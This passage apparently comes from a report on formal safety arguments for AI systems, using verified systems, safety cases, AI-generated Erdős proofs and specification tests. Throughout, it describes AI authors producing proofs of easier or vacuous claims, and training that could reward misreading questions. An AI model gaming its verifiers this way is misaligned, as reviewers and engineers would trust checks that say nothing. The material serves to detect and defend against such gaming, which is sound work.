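The author can also describe the reporting process as a short program in which the cluster writes the log, a script reads it, the assistant copies values into a report, and a formatter lays out the document. The author can then correctly prove that no step in this program changes a number. But the proof assumes that the assistant only copies values, when the real assistant is a language model that composes sentences and can write 5% where the log has 6%.

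The safety case would probably include a diagram of the model with boxes named after the real components, so readers can easily forget that the theorem is about the model, not the running system. The reviewer has to ask what evidence connects the two, and whether that evidence will still apply after the next software update.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists 33 fallacies. One of them, "oversimplification", is citing evidence from a model without showing that the model corresponds to the system.

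Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from a gap of this kind:

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and operating system | 11 | Verdi's server could not restart after a half-written log entry |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a duplicate request |
| Verification tools | 3 | When part of IronFleet's verifier crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
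| The protocols, or rules by which the servers coordinate | 0 | |

The proofs relied on a description of how the connecting code and its surroundings behaved, and that description was wrong in 11 cases. In one of them, even a function that Verdi's developers had verified crashed. Their proof didn't account for memory, and the function ran out of it when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

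The zero in the table counts in favor of formal proof, because the protocols are notoriously difficult to implement and Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in them. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four unverified systems. They warn against a direct comparison because the unverified systems are larger, with more features and many more users, and because three research prototypes are a small sample. Still, the proofs seem to have worked well on the parts they covered.

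### Making the claim vacuous

Perhaps the checker's designers want to allow for provisional results, so they require a match only for numbers that the assistant has marked "final". Let $F(r)$ be the set of those numbers in a report $r$, and let $M(n)$ mean that the number $n$ matches the log. The specification is

$$\forall n \in F(r):\ M(n).$$

The assistant never marks any number "final". Every report now passes, including one in which all the numbers are wrong.

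This follows from what "every" means in logic. The formula is short for

$$\forall n\ \bigl(n \in F(r) \rightarrow M(n)\bigr).$$

An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If $F(r)$ is empty, the first part is false for every number, so no number can make the statement false, and it is true. By the same reasoning, "every number marked 'final' *fails* to match the log" is also true. In ordinary conversation, saying that all the bridges on an island have passed inspection implies that the island has bridges, but in formal logic it does not.

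A *vacuous claim* is a formal statement that is true only because nothing ever meets its conditions or because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose the author assumes that every run has exactly one result in the log, and also that some run restarted and has exactly two. Then $1 = 2$, and subtracting 1 from both sides gives $0 = 1$. For any value $v$ in the report and any value $w$ in the log, multiplying both sides by $v - w$ gives $0 = v - w$, so $v = w$. It follows from these assumptions that every number in the report matches every number in the log, and a proof assistant will accept the proof because each step is valid.

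A vacuous theorem looks like any other on the page. A reviewer can ask the author for a real report that meets all the theorem's conditions and has at least one number marked "final", and for a report that the checker rejects. If the author can't produce both, the theorem may be worthless. Software can do some of the search for these examples.

Fonseca and colleagues found a related mistake in a small photo-sharing program that came with Chapar. If a user sees a notice about a new photo, the photo should be there too. A programmer meant to check for the photo but instead checked again for the notice, which the program had already confirmed was there. The second check could never fail, so passing it gave no evidence that the photo was there, and nothing else in the program checked for the photo.

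### Splitting the top claim around the proofs

The original safety case for the research assistant had four subclaims, and only C1 had a proof. The author can split C1 into six subclaims and prove them all: numbers in the tables match the log, numbers in the text match, labels match, units are right, rounding is right, and the report mentions only runs that exist.

The author then replaces C2, C3 and C4 with a single subclaim, "Engineers review each report before acting on it", and cites the company policy that requires this review. The author addresses the quality of the experiments in a context note, "Experiments follow the company's standard methods."

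The share of subclaims with proofs has risen from a quarter to six out of seven, although nobody has learned anything about missing runs, exaggerated wording or misreadings. Every sentence in the argument can still be true. A reader sees a diagram with six well-supported boxes and a seventh at the edge, and she may not look at the context note, because authors don't normally have to support context with evidence.

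She could ask the author to imagine that all six proved subclaims are true but a report still misleads an engineer, and then to explain what went wrong and which part of the diagram should have covered it. In the filter report, the problem is the missing runs, which used to have their own subclaim.

Greenwell and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a safety case for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The safety case gave four premises for the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three were that various aspects of the training had a specification, which doesn't help anyone judge whether the training would work.

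In a separate safety case for the whole of European airspace, one argument covered each region on its own but not the handover between controllers when an aircraft crosses from one region to another. Every region could therefore follow its safety rules while the airspace as a whole was unsafe.

### Paper safety before AI

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer had completed by 2005, had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

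The organisations involved in the Nimrod safety case treated it as a paperwork exercise and assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the contractor's reports left 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified.

The Nimrod safety case is an imperfect example of an argument in which every sentence is true, because some of its important sentences were false. The contractor wrote that the part of the aircraft where the fire started had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither. The contractor also wrote that crews used the hot air duct only when starting the engines, but they used it throughout the flight. The claim about insulation is a closer example. The safety case described the ducting as insulated, and it did have insulation, but with gaps,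 and some sections had none.

Haddon-Cave's criticisms of military safety cases in general are more relevant to an AI author. In his speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained of a culture of "paper safety", in which authors gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He had seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and warned that there is "a false comfort in complexity". He also said that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, thinks that one academic critique of safety cases gives the Nimrod crash too much weight, and a single disaster can't show how common such failures are.

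Greenwell and colleagues counted fallacies in only three safety cases. Two of them read each argument and recorded the fallacies they found. They agreed on 29 in the aircraft-separation case, 14 in the whole-airspace case, and two in a case for storing radioactive waste in Switzerland. They assumed that nobody had tried to deceive.

The total of 29 makes the aircraft-separation case look worse than it probably was, because about half of the 29 are the same faulty inference repeated. Only four appear on both reviewers' lists, partly because one reviewer stopped recording the repeated inference after the first few times. The counts show that people write safety arguments with irrelevant support, but not how often they do so in general.

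### Declared narrowing and drift

Any proof about a real system needs some restrictions, so a reviewer who rejected every narrowed claim would have to reject every proof. Narrowing a claim is legitimate when the author states the restriction where readers will see it and argues that the excluded cases are harmless, impossible, or covered by other evidence. If the author omits either step, the argument has drifted from the claim that matters.

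The radioactive-waste case had to cover at least ten million years, and it assumed that anyone who might disturb the site would have roughly today's technology. Greenwell and colleagues point out that future inventions could overturn this assumption, but they find it hard to see how the case could have avoided it. Any reader can at least find the assumption and disagree with it. The case also says that a panel of experts chose which scenarios to examine. Greenwell and colleagues wanted it to list some of the scenarios the panel had rejected, with reasons, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the panel left out something important.

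IronFleet's developers didn't disclose that they had narrowed their claim until after the bug report, when they added a comment to the source code explaining that the specification doesn't cover duplicate requests. The comment helps programmers who read it, but someone who only hears that the system is "verified" will still expect too much.

Small restrictions also compound. Suppose an author makes five in different parts of a long document, and each keeps 80% of the remaining risk within the argument's scope. A reviewer who considers them one at a time might accept each as reasonable, but together they leave the argument covering only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the original risk.

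One remedy is to state every restriction in the top claim. For the research assistant, the claim would become "In reports that use the standard template, every number marked 'final' matches the log, provided that the log is accurate." An engineer can then judge whether that is enough to rely on. If she would have approved the assistant under the original wording but not under this one, the drift in the claim affected her decision.

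John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, suggested a similar change for military aircraft. Haddon-Cave reports that they thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and should point out where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave went further and recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The UK government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected the new name.

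## What AI-generated mathematics shows about correct but beside-the-point proofs

People wrote the safety cases and program proofs described so far, but in mathematics, researchers have counted how often an AI system's correct proofs answer the wrong question. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,179 problems posed by Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems that the site still marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 63 of Aletheia's answers were correct mathematics, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

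This is a direct measurement of correct proofs that miss the point, probably the clearest available, though it is not about safety.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, so no proof assistant checked them. An AI verifier inside Aletheia passed 212 as potentially correct. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then reviewed these quickly, accepting some misjudgements to leave a manageable number for specialists. The specialists examined the remaining 27 and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

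Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out like this:

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A quarter of the graded answers were correct but beside the point. Removing the flawed proofs eliminated none of these 50 answers, so their share rose to 79% (50 of the remaining 63).

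Feng and colleagues found checking the mathematics easier than the last stage, which took them the most time. In that stage, they investigated whether each solution already existed in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. The count of 13 had been substantially higher before that stage, and it fell again when outside experts saw the solutions.

A proof can also be correct, answer the intended question, and still matter very little. Eight of the 13 solutions turned out to exist in the literature already. One of them was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't know they had solved an Erdős problem. The other five seemed to be new, but the specialists thought that none of them would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

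### Why the other 50 missed

Feng and colleagues blame ambiguous conventions for most of the misses. Nobody had given Aletheia the explanations of technical terms on Bloom's site, so it often picked a different but equally legitimate meaning. For example, "convolution" can refer to two ways of combining a pair of sequences, one that groups terms by the sum of their positions and one that groups them by the product. Picking the wrong one changes the problem and may make it much easier.

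In other cases, the problem as written was too easy because someone had miscopied it or left out a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Feng and colleagues do not suggest that a reward for easy proofs led Aletheia to these versions, and they did not test whether one did.

Problem 75 shows how hard a faulty statement can be to spot. A graph is a collection of points with lines joining some of them, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. In Problem 75, as the website gave it, the question is whether there is a graph with chromatic number $\aleph_1$ (the smallest uncountable infinity) whose finite pieces are still easy to colour, in the sense that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and all large enough $n$, each piece with $n$ points contains more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ points with no lines between them.

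Aletheia found a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson that supplies a suitable graph. In this graph, a piece with $n$ points needs at most $\log_2\log_2 n + 3$ colours. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour gives an unjoined set of at least

$$\frac{n}{\log_2\log_2 n + 3}$$

points. With $n = 2^{64}$, for instance, nine colours are enough, so at least a ninth of the points have no lines between them. For large $n$ this is always more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, which completes the proof.

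Aletheia's proof is correct and the problem it solves isn't trivial, but the experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted recognised that it wasn't the intended problem. The intended problem also requires the graph to have only $\aleph_1$ points, and Aletheia's proof doesn't limit the number of points. A different DeepMind model proved a stronger version of the website's problem using a graph with more than $\aleph_1$ points, though the mathematicians had to repair one step.

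The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, although he stated it correctly in a 1982 paper and in another paper from 1995. A reviewer who compared the proof with the website, and the website with its source, would have found no discrepancy.

### How selection alone produces the pattern

A solver can end up with mostly irrelevant proofs even if it doesn't prefer easy problems. As an invented example, suppose it attempts 1,000 problems and misreads 30% of them. The misread versions are usually easier by accident, so it solves 80% of them, compared with 5% of the problems it reads as intended. It then has $300 \times 0.8 = 240$ correct proofs of the wrong statement and $700 \times 0.05 = 35$ of the right one. About 87% of its correct proofs answer the wrong question, even though it read most of the problems correctly.

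In general, let $m$ be the share of problems that the solver misreads, $s_w$ its success rate on the wrong versions and $s_r$ its success rate on the right ones. Then

$$\frac{\text{correct proofs of the wrong question}}{\text{correct proofs of the right question}} = \frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{s_w}{s_r}.$$

For Aletheia, the left side is 50/13, or about 3.8. Nobody reported what share of the 700 problems it attempted in the wrong version. If the share was 30%, it got 50 correct answers from 210 wrong versions (24%) and 13 from 490 right ones (2.7%), so its success rate was about nine times as high on the wrong versions. If the share was only 10%, the rate was about 35 times as high. Either seems possible. Selection could therefore account for the whole result, but the formula doesn't establish that it did.

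The formula also suggests that if the imaginary solver improves until it can solve 40% of the problems it reads correctly, the share of irrelevant proofs will fall from 87% to 46%. But if people respond by giving it harder problems, and it can solve only 1% of those it reads correctly, the share will rise to 97%.

### A problem that was trivial as written

Problem 728 is a smaller example that a reader can check by hand. It asks how large the gap $a + b - n$ can be when $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. An early version in Lean asked whether, for any positive $\varepsilon$ and $C$, there are whole numbers that satisfy this condition with $a$ and $b$ both larger than $\varepsilon n$ and

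$$a + b > n + C\log n.$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, we can set $a = b = n$. The gap is then $n$, which is larger than $C\log n$ once $n$ is big enough, and the divisibility condition only requires that $n!\,n!$ divide itself. This solves the problem for every such $\varepsilon$, but we learn nothing from the solution.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large open collection of Lean problems maintained by Google DeepMind, traces the fault to the informal source. The repaired version considers only small $\varepsilon$ and adds an upper limit, $a + b < n + C'\log n$ for any $C' > C$. Letting $a = b = n$ no longer works, because $a + b$ is then $2n$, which exceeds this limit for large $n$.

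AI systems then solved the intended problem on the second attempt. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had translated it into Lean. But the website's wording of the problem was vague, and the proof settled only one reading of it. Participants in the site's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result and worked out which version should count as the problem. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced the new proof on 6 January. Forum participants came to regard #728 as the first Erdős problem that an AI system had fully resolved on its own.

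The systems could handle the intended question within two days of the first announcement, but people had to tell them which question it was.

### How often formal statements are faulty

The Formal Conjectures collection has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its contributors have fixed 291 "misformalizations", formal statements that don't faithfully capture the intended mathematics, and sorted them by cause:

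| What went wrong | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translation into Lean changed or dropped part of the text | 140 (48%) | A missing condition made a statement false |
| The translator overlooked how Lean defines something | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" also covered the zeros after a polynomial's last term |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 (8%) | The source meant only sufficiently large numbers |
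| The statement changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | "At most $\aleph_0$" became "exactly $\aleph_0$" |
| The translator misjudged Lean's syntax | 9 (3%) | A bracket was in the wrong place |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 (under 1%) | Problem 728 |

The polynomial example would have produced vacuous claims. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power, and the coefficients of powers that don't appear in it are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

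Translation into Lean accounts for 252 of the 291 faults, whereas Aletheia, which worked in prose, mostly made mistakes about conventions. Formalizing a claim forces the author to settle what its words mean, but it also adds a step at which the meaning can change.

The 291 faults are only the ones somebody noticed, so they don't give an error rate. An audit of 100 statements from the collection comes closer to one, finding that at least 14 were unfaithful. Of those 14, seven were at least as hard to prove as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. This counts against the constructed example's assumption that wrong versions are nearly always easier.

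Three in a hundred can still be enough. Suppose a prover solves 80% of the weakened statements and 2% of the other 97. It will on average produce 2.4 proofs of weakened statements and about 1.9 of the rest, so over half of its successes will be suspect. (The audited sample contained no open problems, so the true share of weakened statements among those could be higher or lower.)

The collection's maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, DeepMind's proving system, on the whole collection. They report that inspecting its proofs and disproofs "primarily reveals misformalizations", and they use the results to find and fix faulty statements.

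Careful human review doesn't remove all the faults either. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated the main results of 50 published papers into Lean and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the translations, and the audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false.

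### Whether newer systems still do this

Nobody seems to have repeated the Aletheia count with a stronger model, so it's hard to say whether the share of irrelevant proofs has fallen. Later results are mixed and seem to depend at least as much on who wrote the question as on how good the solver is.

AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind agent that combines a Gemini model with feedback from Lean, attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures collection. It resolved nine statements, from seven problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) judge that it unambiguously resolved four of the seven problems. For one of the others, it settled the question under two possible meanings of "density", but the question remains open under a third. For another, it settled only a variant of the problem.

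The same agent did better on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures the agent resolved and found no misformalizations, though it says faulty conjectures can be expected to be easier to resolve than sound ones. The reviewers may have found none because the encyclopedia lists the first terms of each sequence, so a translator can compare a formal definition with known values.

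*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (October 2026) reports further defects in the Formal Conjectures collection. Problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle that a set of points must contain. The formal version allowed negative areas and let the same point serve as two corners. A triangle with a repeated corner has zero area, so the smallest area could never be above zero, wherever the points were.

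It also describes a problem with questions that ask for a value, where the solver has to supply both the value and the proof. If the question asks for the largest number of objects of some kind, a solver could define its answer as "the largest number of such objects" and prove that this number equals itself. Lean would accept the proof. The benchmark doesn't count such answers, but someone had to foresee them to rule them out.

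Adamczewski and Bloom tried to prevent this by fixing the questions in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures he considered important and difficult. Where a problem had several readings, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. He also reviewed the 18 statements an automated system had translated. A checker accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the chosen statement. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 within the standard budget, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, brought the total to five. All five are results Bloom had said beforehand would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

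Statements written in advance have also helped to confirm major results. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The Formal Conjectures collection already contained a statement of the conjecture, written by people who had no stake in this answer, and a Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample refutes that statement.

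### What carries over to safety arguments

The selection effect should carry over to safety arguments, because it doesn't depend on anything special to mathematics. Suppose an AI writing the research assistant's safety case drafts twenty formal versions of C2, the subclaim that a report leaves out no unfavourable run, and keeps the ones it can prove. The versions that assume a complete log are the easiest to prove, so they are the most likely to be kept. C4, the subclaim that engineers read the report as intended, is an extreme case because it has no formal proof. Its $s_r$ is therefore zero, and any proof the AI offers for it must prove something else.

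Reviewers should also expect to spend more time judging whether an argument is relevant than whether it is correct, as Feng and colleagues did. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recommend assessing the faithfulness of the statement, the correctness of the proof and the significance of the result separately in AI-generated mathematics, with separate evidence for each. The same approach would suit a safety case.

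The 79% figure does not apply to safety cases. DeepMind gave Aletheia problems that mathematicians had left open, which kept its success rate on the intended versions very low. Many claims in a safety case will be routine, so the author may well be able to prove them as intended. A proof that misses the intended claim is also more useful in a safety case. A solution to the wrong version of an Erdős problem is usually worthless, but a proof that every number in a report matches the log rules out one way of misleading an engineer.

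In other respects, mathematicians had an easier task than safety reviewers will have. Problem 75 had a correct statement in print, and experts knew what Erdős had been after. The forum settled on one version of problem 728 within about a day. Safety reviewers, however, have no earlier paper that says exactly what it means for a report not to mislead an engineer. If translators made mistakes in 11 of 50 theorems with the published papers in front of them, they would probably do worse with a claim like that.

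Aletheia also didn't write its own questions, whereas an AI author of a safety case may choose the claim, write the formal version and prove it. Training could make the problem worse. In the constructed example, a misreading leads to an accepted proof 80% of the time and a correct reading only 5% of the time. A system trained on accepted proofs would get sixteen times as much reward per attempt for misreading the question as for reading it correctly. The Aletheia study can't show whether real training has this effect.

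## Testing whether a machine-written specification says anything

An AI system that writes both a specification and its proof can make the proof easy by requiring very little in the specification. A verifier will accept the result, because it checks only that the proof fits the specification. Programmers and mathematicians have developed several tests that software can run to find some of these weak specifications. Researchers have also measured how specifications change when a model's training reward depends on whether the verifier accepts its output. This is probably the closest test so far of whether AI systems drift toward proving what is easy to check instead of what matters.

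The tests show whether a specification rules anything out, but not whether it is relevant to the top claim. For example, a specification of C1, the subclaim that every number in a report matches the log, could do well on most of the tests even if the report misled an engineer.

### Taking the claim away

A vacuity test removes the content of a claim and checks whether the proof still works. It comes from model checking, in which software searches the possible behaviours of a hardware or software design for one that breaks a stated property. The property "every request gets an acknowledgement" passes if the design never sends a request, so a pass alone may not show that the design can acknowledge one. In *Containment Verification* (2026), Moon and Varshney adapt the test to machine-written proofs and credit the original to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues.

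For a theorem in Lean, Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use this procedure:

1. Take a finished theorem with assumptions $A$, goal $G$ and a proof.
2. Replace $G$ with a new statement $Q$ about which nothing is known. Leave $A$ and the proof as they are.
3. Ask Lean to check the proof again.

The proof should now fail. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never depended on what $G$ was. The most likely reason is that the assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

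The test can miss a contradiction if the proof depends on the specific goal. In the earlier constructed example, contradictory assumptions led to a proof that any number $v$ in a report equals any number $w$ in the log. The last step of that proof works only for the goal $v = w$. Replacing the goal with $Q$ breaks the proof, so the worthless theorem passes the test. A more direct approach is to use a prover to search for a contradiction in the assumptions alone, although it may miss one that exists.

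This test also misses claims that are empty only because of how people or programs use the system. For example, the earlier specification covers only numbers marked "final". It would pass even if the assistant never marked a number that way, because its proof still depends on comparing such numbers with the log and fails when the goal changes.

Mei and Douglas also flag a theorem if one of Lean's automatic methods can prove it in a single step. Many sound theorems are that easy to prove, so this check produces false alarms. On three collections of Lean statements from other researchers, their vacuity checks flagged 39 statements. Thirteen were already labeled "incorrect", expert review found defects in five more, and 21 were false alarms. Two of the three collections had no finished proofs, so the goal-replacement test could not run on them.

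### Putting a fault in

In a mutation test, the tester puts one deliberate fault into a copy of the system and runs the verifier on it with the specification unchanged. If the verifier accepts the faulty copy, the specification doesn't cover that fault. Moon and Varshney take their version from IronSpec, a 2024 method by Goldweber and colleagues for testing specifications. Fonseca and colleagues in effect ran a mutation test by hand when they switched off IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests.

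The table shows how this works for C1, using the invented report on the harmful-answer filter. Each row makes one change to an honest version of that report, which gives the results of all eight runs.

| Deliberate fault | Does C1's checker reject the report? |
|---|---|
| Change one run's result from 10% to 6% | Yes |
| Swap the results of the 12% run and the 5% run | Yes |
| Leave out the six runs that showed little or no benefit | No |
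| Call the average improvement "substantial" | No |
| Remove every number | No |

The checker catches two of the five faults. Missing the other three doesn't make C1 false, because C2 and C3 are supposed to cover missing runs and exaggerated wording. But a reviewer who had assumed that C1 proves honest reporting would learn within minutes that it doesn't.

The result depends heavily on who picks the faults. An author could pick 100 small changes to the numbers, and the checker would catch all 100. It would be better for someone else to pick the faults, starting from the ways a report could mislead an engineer. A person also has to look at the faults that get through, since some are harmless. Reordering the runs, for example, shouldn't cause a rejection.

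*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the test that changes only the program's output, not the program itself. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. A Dafny specification has *preconditions*, which the program's inputs must meet, and *postconditions*, which its output must meet.

One of their examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A model might write the precondition that the list isn't empty and the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. The verifier accepts this, because the program meets it. To see how much it rules out, Huang and colleagues pair real inputs with wrong outputs:

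| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | With an added requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Allows it | Rejects it |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Allows it | Rejects it |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Allows it | Allows it |

The weak specification scores 1 out of 4. The version in the last column drops the precondition and adds that the result must be in the list if the list isn't empty, which raises the score to 3. The verifier gives both versions the same verdict.

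A specification can get a perfect score because it is accurate or because the tests are too easy. When one does, Huang and colleagues ask a language model to look for wrong outputs that the specification might still accept. This search depends on the model's ability to think of such outputs.

### Keeping the author away from the code

Another precaution, taken before any testing, is to keep the program hidden from the AI system that writes the specification. If the system can see the program, it may just describe what the program does. For C1, an author who has seen that the checker skips charts could write "every number outside a chart matches the log", and the proof would succeed. An author who knew only that engineers rely on the reports would be more likely to write "every number matches the log", and the proof would fail until someone fixed the checker.

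An *information barrier* prevents the first outcome. One person or model writes the property from a description of the system's inputs and outputs, without access to the code, and then the property is locked. Whoever writes the proof can see the code but can't change the property. Moon and Varshney state the benefit formally. If $P$ is the property, $I$ the implementation, $R$ the description and template the model receives, and $\theta$ the model's weights, then

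$$\mathrm{MI}(P; I \mid R, \theta) = 0.$$

$\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information. In words, once we know which model wrote the property and what that model received, knowing the implementation gives us no further information about the property.

Information about the code can still reach the property through $R$ and $\theta$. In Moon and Varshney's system, a language model explores the code to write the interface description, so choices in the code could influence the property through that description. A model may also have been trained on the code of a public program. The barrier also doesn't ensure that the property is a good one. An author who knows little about the system may leave out something important or use terms that don't fit.

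### Four runs that passed every gate

Moon and Varshney combined these methods in a pipeline that writes specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, a small open-source framework for running AI agents. They required that an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and stop after a fixed number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny. They gave Opus a template that already had fields for recording the files read, the tools called and the number of steps.

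A specification had to pass three gates before the final verification:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse the files and check their types within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The pipeline cuts the invariant down to a basic requirement that the data be well formed, and empties the supporting proofs. Verification must now fail.
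- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Again, verification must fail.

The last gate is a mutation test that damages the proof file rather than the framework. If a specification fails a gate, the model can revise the proof file and try again, up to a set limit, but it can't change the main theorem.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agent programs, each with and without the information barrier. All four specifications passed all three gates and the final verification. On the first program, which reads files, the template fitted well and the barrier made little difference. Without the barrier, the model added a few details from the code, such as which step comes first, but the specification still ruled out some behaviour.

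The second program searches a collection of documents and may read only those on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. Behind the barrier, the model used the tool fields instead, treating each document read as a tool call and the approved documents as approved tools. The resulting property is awkward to read, but it does restrict which documents the agent can open.

Without the barrier, the model could see that the program had documents and no tools. It left the list of tool calls empty at every step and correctly noted in a comment that this program had no tool rule. But the safety property still required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, so with no recorded calls it was vacuously true. The specification did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

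The vacuity gate missed this because it tests the invariant as a whole. The proof depended on other parts of the invariant, so it broke when nearly all of the invariant was removed, and the gate reported success. Moon and Varshney propose also checking, for each part of the safety property, that the system can reach a state in which that part has something to restrict. Here, that check would require a run with at least one recorded tool call, and no such run exists.

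The four runs on two programs show that a specification can pass a vacuity test and a mutation test even when one of its safety properties is empty, but they can't show how often this happens. The runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the runs with it, because the model had the whole code base to read.

### Translating back into prose

Back-translation compares the meaning of a formal statement with the sentence it is supposed to express. Mei and Douglas give one model the Lean statement and all the definitions it uses, but remove the comments so that the model has to rely on the code. This model translates the statement into plain English. Another model compares the translation with the original source and labels the result "faithful", "diverge" or "uncertain". Mei and Douglas use separate models partly because a single model may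 notice a discrepancy and ignore it.

For C1, the back-translation would be something like "every number in the report has a log entry with the same label and value". That matches "every number in the report matches the log" but not "the report is honest", so the judge needs to compare it with the sentence that engineers will read. Names can also mislead the translator. If the author calls the property `Faithful`, that word remains after the comments are removed, so a cautious tester might replace it with a neutral label before translation.

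Mei and Douglas developed their tests while using AI agents to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a standard reference work, into Lean. For equation 7.13.5, the agents wrote a statement that the judge called faithful even though its assumptions contradicted each other.

The equation concerns the points $x + iy$ at which a function called the Fresnel integral equals zero. Infinitely many of these points have both $x$ and $y$ positive, and the DLMF lists those in order of distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed that the list contained all of them and was in order of increasing $x$.

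No such list can exist. Along the DLMF's list, $y$ approaches zero. It is about 0.15 for the tenth zero and 0.027 for the thousandth, by the DLMF's leading approximation. The function also has a mirror symmetry, so if $x + iy$ is a zero, $y + ix$ is too. There are therefore zeros with arbitrarily small $x$, so no zero has the smallest $x$. But a list in order of increasing $x$ would have to start with the smallest. The theorem would hold whatever its conclusion, because its assumptions can't all be true.

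All the other judging methods that Mei and Douglas compared also accepted the statement. The translation orders the zeros by real part instead of absolute value. This is a tiny change in the text, and it takes some mathematics to see why it ruins the theorem. A review of the finished proof uncovered the mistake. Mei and Douglas added the vacuity check because of this case, and the check catches it.

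Back-translation also can't find a mistake in the source. One graduate-level problem claimed that a certain bound holds for a whole class of functions. The Lean version was accurate and the judges accepted it, but the claim is false for $e^z$, which a numerical check found by calculating actual values. In the collection containing this problem, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and experts found real defects in all 41. Sampling can also miss errors that appear only at a few exceptional points or in a narrow range of inputs. The nearest equivalent for C1 would be to run the checker on old reports already known to be right or wrong.

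Mei and Douglas measured how well the combined checks worked on three collections with labels:

| Method | Incorrect statements among those accepted | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8%, 1.9%, 9.2% | 45.1%, 38.4%, 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7%, 4.4%, 14.8% | 17.6%, 11.4%, 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0%, 9.2%, 21.4% | 12.1%, 3.3%, 0.6% |

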